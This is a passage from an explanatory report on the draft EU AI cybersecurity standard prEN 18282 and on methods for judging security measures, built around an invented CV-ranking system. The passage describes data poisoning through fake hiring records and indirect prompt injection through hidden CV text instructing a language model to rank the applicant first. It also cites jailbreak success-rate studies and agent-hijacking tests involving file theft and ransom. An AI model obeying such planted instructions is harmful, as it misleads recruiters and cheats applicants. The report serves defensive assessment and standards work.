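The company also has to know which assets it is protecting, meaning anything of value that an attacker might damage, steal or misuse. Clause 6.3 covers cybersecurity-relevant assets, and Annex D covers AI-specific ones. Annex D is normative, so users of the standard must follow it. Annexes A to C are informative, so the examples of threats, vulnerabilities and measures in Annex A are only guidance.

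An asset list for the ranking software could start with the uploaded records and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It should also include what the draft calls configuration, which covers system prompts and other settings that influence a model's behaviour. If the software uses a language model, somebody who rewrites its system prompt can change every ranking without altering the weights or the training data. A provider that leaves the system prompt off the list will probably not look for weaknesses in it later.

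### Vulnerabilities and threats

Clause 7 covers identifying AI-specific vulnerabilities, and clause 8 covers threats. Each has a subclause on the links to the other and to measures. For example, the hiring company could record that its model learns from records customers upload (vulnerability), that a training firm might open accounts to promote its certificate (threat), and that the company therefore limits how many records each customer can contribute (measure). An assessor can then ask what each measure is for. If the company has bought a tool that hides the model's confidence scores but has recorded no threat that the tool would hinder, the assessor has no goal to judge it against.

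The draft's definitions determine what a provider looks for, and several differ from the Act's wording. The Act limits data poisoning to the training data set. The draft also counts poisoning of data that a system uses during inference, when the finished model is running, or retrieves from elsewhere. Suppose the ranking software looks up descriptions of professional certificates in an online database before it scores a CV. A firm that edits its own entry would be poisoning data under the draft, even though the model never trains on that entry.

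The draft also uses "model poisoning" more broadly than the Act does. The Act mentions pre-trained components used in training, and the draft adds manipulation of a model's parameters, architecture or training process. This is close to the wider meaning that Nolte and colleagues use.

The draft defines an adversarial example more narrowly than the Act does, as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical one. This fits an image with altered pixels, but a whole paragraph hidden in a CV is hardly a small change. The draft's definition of model evasion has no such limit and would cover the CV if the paragraph changed the ranking. The draft defines prompt injection separately. An injection is direct when the attacker gives instructions to the system as input, and indirect when the attacker places them in data that the system processes later, such as a document. Hidden text in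 a CV fits the indirect kind better, because the recruiter is the one using the system.

The draft defines a "model flaw", a term Nolte and colleagues found hard to define, as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system. A note adds that model flaws exist independently of external attacks. If the hiring company finds a flaw before any attacker does, the definition seems to exclude it, but the note seems to include it. The note makes more sense, since a provider should fix flaws before someone exploits them. The draft's definition of operational vulnerabilities uses "can be exploited", and the same wording would solve the problem here.

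The draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity problems, such as the administrator's weak password in the earlier example. An earlier version of the Commission's request, quoted in BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, included attacks on the underlying computer infrastructure. Those attacks still fall under Article 15(5), so a provider that follows prEN 18282 will need another basis for its conventional security, such as the route through the Cyber Resilience Act.

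### Which risks count, and who accepts them

Clause 9 covers the relevant risks and their acceptance. The draft defines risk in two ways, and the choice between them can change the result. The general definition comes from the AI Act and refers simply to harm. The definition of "cybersecurity risk for AI systems", adapted from the Cyber Resilience Act, combines the probability of an incident with the size of the loss or disruption it causes. A note to that definition refers to "harm to an organization".

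Suppose the fake records move certificate holders up the lists, so 300 better-qualified applicants miss interviews. The employers still fill their vacancies and notice nothing, and the hiring company loses no customers. The risk is close to zero if measured by loss to an organisation, but it is considerable for the applicants. The introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the better reading is that the applicants' losses count. Still, an assessor should check whose losses the company entered in its risk table before looking at the scores.

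The draft standard does not create a separate risk management system. The results are meant to feed into the provider's overall risk management, which JTC 21 covers in another draft, prEN 18228. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), as that draft is titled, also went to enquiry in May 2026. The division makes sense because whether a remaining risk is acceptable depends on more than security. The company might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of poisoning if recruiters read every application themselves and use the ranking only to decide where to start. But an assessor may then need both standards to determine how much remaining risk is too much.

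### The grid of attacks and functions

Clause 10, on selecting and implementing measures, has a subclause for each combination of the Act's five attack classes and its five functions. The older request quoted by BSI asked only for measures to "prevent and control" attacks, so the grid follows the final text of the Act. Arranged as a table, the subclauses look like this:

| Attack class | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
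|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10.1.1 | 10.1.2 | 10.1.3 | 10.1.4 | 10.1.5 |
| Model poisoning | 10.2.1 | 10.2.2 | 10.2.3 | 10.2.4 | 10.2.5 |
| Adversarial attacks or model evasion | 10.3.2 | 10.3.3 | 10.3.4 | 10.3.5 | 10.3.6 |
| Confidentiality attacks | 10.4.1 | 10.4.2 | 10.4.3 | 10.4.4 | 10.4.5 |
| Model flaws | 10.5.1 | 10.5.2 | 10.5.3 | 10.5.4 | 10.5.5 |

The third row starts at 10.3.2 because a general subclause comes first. The contents list for the German edition, in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has no general subclause, so 10.3.2 there is about detection. A citation of these numbers is therefore ambiguous unless it names the edition.

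Clause 10.6, on threats related to generative AI models, stands outside the grid and has no subclauses for the five functions.

The next table fills in the row for data poisoning. The measures are invented for the ranking software and do not come from the draft. The table uses the draft's definitions of "detect" and "control", and the ordinary security meanings of the other three functions.

| Function | What the measure does | Invented example for fake hiring records |
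|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stops an attack before it takes effect | The company checks that new customers are real employers before they can upload records |
| Detect | Identifies an attack or an attempted attack | The company compares each new model with the previous one and looks for odd shifts in the rankings |
| Respond | Stops a detected attack from doing further harm | The company withholds the new model and suspends the suspect accounts |
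| Resolve | Removes the cause and repairs the damage | The company deletes the fake records, retrains the model and ranks the affected applicants again |
| Control | Limits or contains the consequences over time | No customer can supply more than 0.5% of the training records |

"Control" is the least obvious of the five functions. Security specialists commonly use the word for any measure, and the draft's Annex B, "Recommended organizational controls", appears to do the same. In the definitions, however, the word means only a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of threats or attacks over time. The cap on records fits this definition because it works even if nobody notices the attack. A provider that uses "control" in the wide sense might list a login check under this function and believe it had dealt with the consequences of an attack.

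Some measures belong in more than one column. The company's filter detects suspicious records and, by deleting them, prevents the model from learning from them. It doesn't help the applicants if fake records get through, so the company would still have to consider response, resolution and control. A grid makes such gaps easy to see. The Act and the draft's scope both require measures "where appropriate", which suggests that a provider may leave a box empty if it has a good reason.

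The columns also fit some rows better than others. After a poisoning attack, the company can delete the fakes and train a clean model, but after a confidentiality attack, it can't make the attacker forget an applicant's medical history. "Resolve" can then only mean something weaker, such as closing the leak and warning the applicant. An assessor who expected the same degree of repair in every row would fail every provider that had suffered a leak.

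An assessor also can't judge the boxes entirely one by one. Twelve accounts at the 0.5% cap could still supply 6% of the training records, so the cap works only as well as the check on new customers. Similarly, fakes subtle enough to get past a filter may also shift the rankings too little for the comparison of models to detect. Two measures that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if their failures are independent, and a competent attacker would look for attacks that beat both.

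### Testing and documentation

Clause 11 covers verification and testing. Its headings include poisoning, adversarial and confidentiality tests, tests of model or algorithm exploitation, and red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers. Other headings cover the points in the life cycle that trigger testing and the assumptions about what an attacker knows. The last subclause, 11.9, is titled "Acceptance criteria".

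The companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a product or process has fulfilled specified requirements. It defines validation as verification where those requirements are also adequate for the intended purpose. If the hiring company plants fake records, retrains the model and finds that no application rises more than three places, it has verified its requirement. Validation also requires showing that three places is a suitable limit for software that affects people's chances of a job, which repeating the same test cannot do.

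Clause 12, on documentation, has headings for circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, technical measures and testing, and instructions for use, so the file can follow the same order as the work. In the hiring company's file, an assessor could start from the 0.5% cap and trace it back to the threat of a training firm with a customer account, then forward to the test in which the company planted fakes. The assessor might find that the company tested one account at its limit but never tried twelve, a gap that would be much harder to find without the file.

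### Whether the criteria are objective

The promise of objective criteria predates the draft's clauses and appears word for word in the original project proposal published by BSI, which drew on the March 2024 text of the AI Act. The proposal quoted a passage from the Commission's request that asked for "suitable organisational and technical solutions" but did not mention criteria, so the proposers aimed for more than that passage required. Whether they achieved this aim has to be judged from the clauses, since the promise is evidence only of their intent.

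The criteria are also limited to deciding whether a solution achieves a "given" goal, and the sentence does not specify who sets that goal. Suppose two companies sell identical ranking software with identical filters. One sets the goal that fake records must not lift any application by more than three places, and the other allows twenty. A test with planted records shows a rise of eleven places for both. Two assessors could agree completely on these results and still fail the first company and pass the second, although applicants would have exactly the same protection from both. The measure would be assessed objectively, but the provider would still make the more important decision of how much manipulation to allow.

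The draft arguably still delivers what its drafters promised. A provider that has to consider twenty-five combinations of attack and function cannot present one good filter as its whole defence. Annex D gives every provider the same starting point for AI-specific assets, and the links between vulnerabilities, threats and measures make an unexplained choice easy to notice. With acceptance criteria as well, two assessors should agree far more often than if they had only the word "appropriate" to go by. Requiring providers to derive their thresholds from a documented risk is also a legitimate way to make the decision checkable.

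Sceptics can reply that all of this describes a documented procedure, and that a company could follow it fully with a filter that barely works. They can also argue that the clause on acceptance criteria is too short to set separate thresholds for twenty-five combinations across every kind of high-risk system. According to the contents list, it takes up only part of page 39, where the two subclauses before it and the clause on documentation after it also start. Clause 10 could contain thresholds too, but it has only about eleven pages for the whole grid.

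Principle 3 in the introduction strengthens the sceptics' case. It allows a provider to use alternative measures where specific techniques are "not reasonably attainable", if the provider can justify them in the technical documentation. Suppose the hiring company decides that retraining the model many times to measure each customer's influence would cost too much, and scans individual records instead. The principle does not require this alternative to protect applicants equally well. An assessor can reject a poor justification, but without a standard of equivalence, assessors may well disagree about which justifications are poor.

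The same principle may be too strict in other cases, because it applies when a technique is out of reach and does not mention alternatives that are better. If a clause required a filter, the company that confirms every hiring record by telephone could not use Principle 3 to skip it, because filters are easy to obtain. The drafters could fix both problems by allowing any alternative that the provider shows to be at least as effective against the same vulnerability.

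Principle 4 is less of a concern, although it sounds like a weaker commitment. Like the Act, it allows for some remaining risk, and it offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. A criterion can still specify precisely how much protection a system needs, just as a crash test has an objective pass mark even though it doesn't guarantee that the driver will survive every accident.

The disagreement is about what clause 11.9 requires of a provider that sets its own threshold. The safeguards that a goal with required evidence needs, including a threshold based on harm to the people affected and fixed before testing, would fit in half a page. Under rules like these, the two ranking companies would have to defend their thresholds of three and twenty places on the same grounds, and an assessor could reject the threshold of twenty. If the clause only requires providers to define and record acceptance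 criteria, both companies pass. Given the clause's length and the wording of Principle 3, the clause is more likely to set out a procedure for justifying thresholds than to supply the thresholds themselves, so assessors will probably still need their own method for deciding when a justification is good enough.

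## Choosing a method for deciding that a measure is sufficient

If clause 11.9 of prEN 18282 leaves providers to justify their own thresholds, assessors will need a way to decide whether a justification passes or fails. Evaluators of ordinary IT products have long faced the same problem, and four of their methods could also work for AI systems. A decision tree takes the assessor through a series of yes-or-no questions. An attack-potential rating measures how much effort a successful attack takes. Determination statements split a requirement into small statements that the assessor checks one at a time. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about the system holds.

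These methods can produce different verdicts on the same measure, as an example in *CEM:2022* (2022) shows. *CEM:2022* is the evaluation manual for Common Criteria, an international IT security scheme also published as ISO/IEC 15408 and 18045. In the example, people log in to a network from scattered terminals with a pass number of four to six digits. They may not repeat a digit or use a run such as 76543. A terminal locks for an hour after the sixth failed attempt, but the count of failures resets after five minutes. Nobody controls who uses a terminal or for how long. The question is whether the limit on guesses protects the network adequately.

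### Decision trees

EN 18031 is a European standard on the cybersecurity of radio equipment, such as routers, connected toys and payment devices. Its first part, CEN/CENELEC's *Common security requirements for radio equipment* (2024), contains 31 numbered requirements in eleven groups, including passwords, updates and secure storage. In each group, the assessor decides whether the device needs the security mechanism and, if so, whether the manufacturer has implemented it properly. The assessor decides this separately for each item, such as each external interface.

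For access control, the tree has four questions about every asset on the device:

1. Does the manufacturer intend the asset to be public? If so, the requirement does not apply.
2. Do the surroundings, such as a locked room, already keep unauthorised people away? If so, it does not apply.
3. Does the law rule out access control here? If so, it does not apply.
4. Does the device control access to the asset? If so, it passes, and otherwise it fails.

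Suppose the terminals connect by radio, so the standard covers them. The network is not public, the terminals stand in the open and no law forbids a login, so the assessor reaches the fourth question. The terminals require a pass number, so they pass. The manufacturer must document this path and give a reason for each answer. The device fails if any reason is wrong or missing, even if the path ends in a pass.

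The assessor examines the device in up to three ways. A conceptual assessment checks the manufacturer's documents and reasoning. A completeness assessment looks for anything the manufacturer left out, for instance by scanning for undocumented interfaces. A sufficiency assessment tests whether the mechanism works.

Logins must separately be "resilient against brute force attacks", in which an attacker tries one code after another. If a device defends against this by limiting attempts, the assessor enters wrong codes and counts how many it takes before the device blocks further attempts. The terminal blocks them after six, as documented, so it should pass this test. The standard does not set a maximum number of attempts or a minimum lockout time. An assessor could still reject the manufacturer's written reasoning, but would have to rely on their own judgement.

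Decision trees help assessors agree because everyone answers the same questions in the same order. If two assessors reach different verdicts, they can find the question they answered differently. However, assessors who follow the rules mechanically will also follow any mistakes in them. For access control, a device fails if any path fails, but under the printed rule for cryptography, it fails only if every path fails or a reason is wrong or missing. A device that encrypts one asset well and another badly would therefore meet the conditions for neither a pass nor a fail, and would be marked "not applicable". This is presumably a slip, but an assessor would have to depart from the text to correct it.

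Even a perfectly drafted decision tree does not settle the hardest question, which is whether a measure is sufficient. CEN/CENELEC concede in an annex that security has no equivalent of a thermometer and no strict definition of when "good is good enough". The result depends on the evaluator's knowledge and view of the threats, so two evaluators may reach different conclusions. According to the annex, the standard's approach improves the outcome but cannot solve this problem.

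### The Commission's restrictions on EN 18031

The European Commission found some of the standard's choices too generous. With the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025), dated 28 January, all three parts of EN 18031 gained a presumption of conformity, but with four restrictions:

- Passwords (all parts): the clauses on default passwords carry a note that the user "can choose to not use any password". A device that allows this gets no presumption.
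- Parental control (Part 2, on personal data): the standard accepts several types of access control for toys and childcare devices, some of which may not work with parental control. A device that does not ensure control by a parent or guardian gets no presumption.
- Updates (Part 3, on devices that handle money): the standard accepts digital signatures, a secure communication channel, access control or another method as a way to check that an update is genuine. The Commission found that none of these alone is enough for financial assets, so the criteria give no presumption.
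- Explanations (all parts): the sections named "rationale" and "guidance" give no presumption, because they do not set specifications.

According to the European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*, manufacturers can keep the presumption for passwords and parental control, and with it the right to assess their own product, by not using the option that the Commission rejected. This does not work for updates because the defect is in the criterion itself, so a device covered by the criteria in Part 3 needs a third-party assessment whatever its design. Even a company whose payment device combines signatures, a secure channel and access control must go to a notified body.

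The Commission objected where a manufacturer could follow the standard and still leave a serious risk untreated, and how serious a risk is depends on what the device does. It did not object to choice itself, since it left the same four methods unrestricted where Part 1 offers them for checking updates. The Commission could raise the same objection to prEN 18282. If that standard let a provider choose between a filter, a cap on records and a check on new customers, the Commission might accept any one of these for one kind of high-risk system but not for another. Principle 3 of the draft seems more likely to draw this objection, because it lets providers use weaker alternatives and so resembles the note on passwords.

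Exceptions can also be legitimate. In *Cybersecurity Under EN 18031*, a blog post for the test laboratory Nemko, Storhaug (2026) notes that several of the standard's requirements let manufacturers justify leaving out a mechanism, and considers this reasonable in many cases. Without exceptions, the standard would require a login for a device whose only purpose is to broadcast public information.

A decision tree for the hiring company's filter could have three questions: whether outsiders can add training records, whether a measure limits their influence, and whether that limit is tight enough. The company might argue that the assessment should end at the first question because its customers are known employers, not outsiders. The assessor would then have to check whether the company really verifies who they are. The second question is easy to answer because the filter exists. The third is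 the hard one, and the tree includes no method for answering it.

Machine learning also undermines the item-by-item approach. An assessor can often judge a device's interfaces separately, but training mixes every customer's records into one model. A tree that assessed each customer account separately would pass the training firm's twelve accounts, since each stays below the cap. The tree should therefore start from the attacker and cover every account that one attacker could control.

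Trees take little effort to apply, although the paperwork grows with the number of assets. Manufacturers can reduce the paperwork by grouping assets that have the same access path and protection.

### Attack potential

The Common Criteria approach starts from the attack and gives it points for the effort it needs. The manual's table has five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | A day or less 0, up to a week 1, up to a fortnight 2, up to a month 4, up to two months 7, up to three 10, up to four 13, up to five 15, up to six 17, longer 19 |
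| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more beyond High. Before the evaluation, the developer states which level the product should withstand. The evaluator then lists possible attacks, rates them and, where necessary, tries them. The product fails if any successful attack scores at or below the stated level. If a successful attack scores higher, the evaluator reports it as a residual vulnerability, but the product still passes.

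For the terminal, the manual assumes that the user has picked a four-digit number. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 such numbers without a repeated digit. Excluding the seven rising runs and seven falling runs leaves 5,026. An attacker who makes five guesses and then waits for the count to reset can make sixty guesses an hour. On average they need 2,513 guesses, which takes just under 42 hours.

The attack takes less than a week (1 point) and needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment (0 points each). The manual gives a total of 1, which implies unlimited access (0 points). But its text calls the access "easy", which would add a point and make the total 2. The manual also defines easy access as less than a day, so a strict reader would rate the 42 hours as "moderate" and get 5. All three totals fall in the lowest band, so the terminal fails at every level. Near the edge of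 a band, a four-point difference could reverse the verdict.

The lock works exactly as documented, which is what the test in EN 18031 checks, but an amateur who works at it for two days can get past it. An attack potential rating reveals this weakness because it measures how much effort an attacker needs to defeat the lock.

Shared rating tables and detailed records help evaluators agree. The manual requires them to document each penetration test in enough detail that a colleague could repeat it and get an equivalent result. But the Common Criteria also state that the points are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the technology. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has adjusted them for one type of product in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), which has its own rating table.

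AI systems would also need their own table. Suppose two assessors rate the training firm's attack on the ranking software, in which the firm opens customer accounts and uploads copied records with its certificate added. One assessor counts the work the firm puts in, while the other counts the time until the attack takes effect, which depends on when the company next retrains its model.

| Factor | Assessor A | Assessor B |
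|---|---|---|
| Time | One week of work: 1 | Three months until the new model is in use: 10 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy, because uploading takes an afternoon: 1 | Difficult, because the accounts must stay open for over a month: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 5 (Basic) | 23 (High) |

If the company had promised that the software would withstand Enhanced-Basic attacks, Assessor A would fail the software and Assessor B would pass it. The manual defines elapsed time in terms of the "effort required to mount the attack", which favours Assessor A, since waiting takes no effort. But the definition wasn't written with retraining in mind, and a committee would have to settle the point before anyone used the table on poisoning.

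Machine learning causes two other difficulties. Attacks on a model can succeed to different degrees, so evaluators need a threshold before they can sort them into successful and unsuccessful ones. Fake records may lift an application by two places or by eleven, whereas a guessed pass number either opens the network or doesn't. The manual is also based on the assumption that analysing a vulnerability yields a step-by-step script that works on another copy of the product. But a retrained model is not quite the same product, so a script that worked before retraining may fail afterwards, or the reverse.

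The method fits better where it is clear whether an attack has succeeded and effort is the main obstacle. An attacker who wants to copy the ranking model has to send it many applications and record the answers. If the assessor decides in advance how closely a copy must match the original, they can rate the time, access and skill needed to make one. A query limit then has a measurable benefit, because it moves the attack into a higher band.

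This method is also the most likely to become expensive. At the lowest levels, evaluators only search public sources for known weaknesses, while at higher levels they work through all the design documents systematically. The European standard EN 17640 makes the cost easier to plan because it defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work for each task, according to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022). But a fixed budget also weakens the conclusion, which is only that evaluators with certain skills found no successful attack in the time they had.

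An ISO/IEC technical report (2022) on the revised Common Criteria distinguishes this attack-based approach from specification-based evaluation, in which evaluators compare the product with a detailed description of what it should do.

### Determination statements

The American standards institute NIST uses a method similar to specification-based evaluation. Its *SP 800-53A* (2022) contains procedures for assessing the controls in SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security and privacy controls. According to *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.3*, from the compliance publisher The Art of Service, a procedure turns each control into determination statements, and the assessor judges each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied".

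To do this, assessors can examine documents and settings, interview staff, or test a mechanism or activity. An older edition of the guide, reposted on the website CSDN, describes a test as a comparison of "actual with expected behavior" under specified conditions. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of notes on the guide, lists four kinds of object to which assessors can apply these methods: specifications, mechanisms, activities and individuals.

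NIST's control on failed logins requires a limit on consecutive failures within a set period and a response, such as a lock, when the limit is exceeded. The organisation chooses the number, the period and the response. For the terminal, the statements could be that it allows no more than five failures in five minutes and locks for an hour after the sixth. The assessor examines the settings, asks an administrator who can change them, enters six wrong numbers, and finds that both statements are satisfied.

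So the lock passes, although it failed the attack-potential rating. The assessor did nothing wrong, because the organisation chose the values and no statement covered their effect. A further statement could cover this effect, for example that an attacker who guesses without a break for a week has less than a 1% chance of success. The terminal would fail this, since an attacker making sixty guesses an hour could try all 5,026 numbers in 84 hours.

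NIST intends the procedures to verify both that controls exist and that they achieve the desired outcomes. How fully they do this depends on how the organisation words the parts it fills in.

ETSI has a consumer version of this method. Its specification TS 103 701 describes how laboratories should assess smart-home and other consumer devices against EN 303 645, ETSI's baseline security standard for such devices. The manufacturer fills in one form on which provisions the device meets and another with the technical details needed for testing. For each provision, the laboratory first checks on paper whether the design is suitable and then tests whether the device matches the description. EN 303 645 also has a provision on guessing, which requires many devices to have a mechanism that makes brute-force attacks over a network "impracticable". The provision requires a result as well as a mechanism,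 but two laboratories may still disagree on whether an attack that takes 42 hours is impracticable.

NIST has begun to adapt its catalogue to AI through overlays, which select controls from the catalogue and tailor them to one type of system (NIST, 2026). It published a concept paper in August 2025 and a discussion draft in January 2026 for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, which would include the ranking software.

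Determination statements for the company's filter could look like this:

- The company has set the share of training records that an attacker might control, and has given reasons.
- The filter scans every new record before each retraining.
- Only two named employees can switch the filter off, and a log records when they do.
- After a tester plants fake records up to the stated share, no test application rises by more than three places.

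Two assessors would probably agree on the second and third statements, because each covers a single fact that they can look up. Splitting a requirement this way makes the method reliable, but it can also distort the overall result. If only the statement about the rankings fails, the company can report that it satisfied three out of four, even though that statement matters more to applicants than the other three combined. A standard should mark such statements as decisive, so that a measure fails if it fails any one of them.

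Comparing actual with expected behaviour also becomes harder. A tester knows exactly what a terminal should do after six wrong numbers, but nobody can specify the right position for every application in a ranking. Training usually involves chance, so two models trained on the same records may rank applicants slightly differently. The expected behaviour is then a range, and a single test can't show whether the filter keeps the model within it. The number of tests needed depends on the threshold and on how much the results vary. Interviews also become less useful, because an engineer can explain who approves a retraining but probably not why the model prefers one applicant to another.

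Assessors can easily adjust how much work an assessment takes. The Art of Service explains that they can work at a basic, focused or comprehensive depth and choose their sample size according to how much assurance they need. For the filter, they could read one month of logs or two years of them. The exception is checking the statement about the rankings, which requires retraining the model however little assurance the company wants.

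### Assurance cases

An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, an argument for why the claim should hold, and evidence for each step of the argument. Engineers have long used such cases for the safety of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre applies the idea to technology products under the name principles-based assurance. It turns security principles into claims about a product and asks for arguments and evidence to support them, where a conventional scheme would prescribe a uniform list of tests.

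For the terminal, the claim could be that nobody can get into the network by guessing a pass number. The argument is that the lock slows attackers down so much that they give up or get caught. The evidence is how many pass numbers are possible and a test of the lock.

The assessor then looks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail even though the evidence is true. One is that nobody watches the terminals, so an attacker could stay for 42 hours without being caught. Another is that there are many terminals, and if each keeps its own count of failures, an attacker with access to ten can guess ten times as fast and needs only about four hours on average. A third is that people like to use dates as pass numbers. The manual advises against birthdays, but the system doesn't block them. The case therefore fails, and for more reasons than the attack-potential rating identified.

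A small case for the ranking software could read as follows, again with invented figures:

- Claim: no outsider can noticeably change the rankings by uploading records.
- Step 1: an outsider cannot supply more than 1% of the training records. Evidence: no customer may supply more than 0.5%, and the company checks that new customers are real employers.
- Step 2: with 1% of the records, an outsider cannot lift any application by more than three places. Evidence: a tester who knew how the filter works planted fakes, retrained the model and compared the rankings.
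- Step 3: if fakes have a larger effect than expected, the company notices before release. Evidence: in a trial, staff compared each new model with the previous one and caught every shift of more than three places.

A search for defeaters finds a weakness in each step of the argument. With a cap of 0.5% per customer, the 1% in step 1 covers an attacker with two accounts, but the training firm could open twelve in the names of small, genuine employers, all of which would pass the check. Step 2 depends on how good the tester's fakes were, and an adaptive attack, designed to overcome this particular filter, might do better. The weakness in step 3 is less obvious. Staff compare each model only with the one before it, so an attacker could shift the rankings by two places at every retraining without any single comparison raising an alarm. After five retrainings, the certificate would move its holders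 up ten places.

To repair step 1, the company could look for accounts with a common owner or similar records and apply the cap to them together. To repair step 3, it could compare every new model with a fixed reference model as well as with the previous one. For step 2, it can only strengthen the evidence by letting better attackers try.

Of the four methods, this one works best for combinations of measures, because whoever writes the argument has to explain how the measures depend on each other. It also makes retraining easier to handle, because the company knows which work to repeat. A new model makes the evidence for step 2 out of date, but the customer checks in step 1 remain valid.

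It is harder to get assessors to agree. They can use a written argument to find where they disagree, but they have no rule for deciding when they have looked for defeaters long enough. The method also works less well when authors set out to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for its safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for thirty years. The hiring company has a similar incentive to stop after the first convincing version. It would be better to have someone who did not write the case search for defeaters, and to require that the file list any remaining doubts.

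Evidence also gives weaker support to security claims about machine learning systems. For a well-known encryption method, decades of failed public attacks support the claim that the next attack will fail too. A filter that one company built last year has no such record, so an assessor should treat a claim about it as holding only against the attackers the company tested it against.

Writing and reviewing a case requires experts, and little of a case can be reused for another product. A company with ten employees would struggle to produce a good one. Even the four-line case above would be useful, though, and a sector association could publish a template with common defeaters for small providers to answer.

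### How far assessors agree

Few published studies measure how often security evaluators reach the same verdict. The remark in EN 18031 that evaluators may differ is not an experimental finding. The closest evidence comes from vulnerability scoring. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2024) surveyed 196 users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which turns answers about a software flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10. The users rated some elements of widespread types of flaw inconsistently. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave severity ratings that differed from their earlier ones.

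These people scored short descriptions of flaws rather than whole products, so the figure does not carry over directly to attack-potential ratings or to AI. But the task was similar to filling in a points table, and arguably easier than rating an attack on a model. The result suggests that giving assessors the same table is not enough to make their ratings agree. Before publishing criteria, standards bodies could test them at modest cost by giving ten assessors the same file on the same system, comparing the verdicts, and rewriting the questions on which the assessors disagreed.

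Until such trials exist, it seems sensible to use each method for the goals that suit it and to combine them where a measure has several. For the ranking software, an assurance case could provide the overall structure, with determination statements as evidence for the customer checks and the filter. A tree at the start would establish which attacks the company has to consider at all. Each method leaves something for the assessor or the standard to settle beforehand:

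| Kind of goal | Suitable method | Example for the ranking software | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measure exists wherever there is a risk | Decision tree | Every route by which outsiders can add training records has a check | Which exceptions are valid |
| A procedure runs as described | Determination statements, checked by examination and interview | The filter scans all new records before each retraining | The values that the company fills in itself |
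| An effect stays within a limit | Determination statements, checked by testing | Planted fakes lift no test application by more than three places | The limit, the attacker's share of the data and the number of retrainings |
| An attack takes too much effort to be worthwhile | Attack potential | Copying the model through its answers | When a copy counts as successful, and whether waiting counts as effort |
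| Several measures together protect people | Assurance case | No outsider can noticeably change the rankings | Who looks for defeaters, and which ones would fail the case |

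## Setting a threshold and the number of tests

Suppose the hiring company's software uses a language model to read CVs, and some applicants hide a line of white text that tells the model to rank them first. The company adds a scanner that looks for hidden instructions and removes any it finds before the model reads the CV. The company wants to stop hidden text from noticeably improving any applicant's ranking. Before an assessor can check this, the company has to decide what counts as a successful attack, how often attacks may succeed, and how many tests it needs to show that the success rate is within that limit.

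### From a goal to a rate

The company could count an attack as successful if the hidden text lifts an application by more than three places in a list of a hundred, compared with the same CV without that text. It also needs to define a single trial, such as one CV with one hidden instruction, ranked once against the same 99 others. The attack success rate is the share of trials that succeed, so 6 successes in 300 trials give a rate of 2%.

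The choice of unit can change the success rate greatly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study that had reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreaking method and 31% for another, both against Meta's older language model Llama 2. The study had sampled 392 answers to each harmful request for the first method and scored the most promising one, but had sampled only one answer per request for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a smaller version of the model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more varied, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study had reached 88% on that model, though that study used a different judge of success.

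They recommend that testers specify what counts as success, the range of attacks they are sampling, and what the attacker knows and can use. If the criterion is only "attack success rate below 1%", the provider decides all of this.

An average success rate can also hide how often the most harmful attacks succeed. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published by NIST in January 2025, describes attempts to make an AI agent carry out five malicious tasks. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely between tasks. The hiring company should therefore set a stricter threshold for hidden text that makes the model reveal other applicants' details than for hidden text that moves a CV up the list.

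Someone also has to judge each trial. A program can count places in a ranking, but testers often use a second AI model to decide whether an answer is harmful, and that model makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula:

recorded rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises × true rate) + (share of failures the judge miscounts as successes × (1 − true rate))

If the true success rate is 1% and the judge correctly identifies 90% of successes but records 2% of failures as successes, the recorded rate is about 2.9%, and most of the recorded successes are errors. Missing real successes is more dangerous, because it can make a weak measure look perfect. The company should therefore have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, including trials recorded as failures.

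To measure the scanner's effect, the company has to run the same attacks with the scanner switched off. If 2% succeed either way, the scanner does nothing against them. VentureBeat reported such a comparison for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When attackers had 200 attempts at a version that operates a computer through its screen, they succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the attack never worked even without safeguards, so a 0% success rate with safeguards would not show that they helped.

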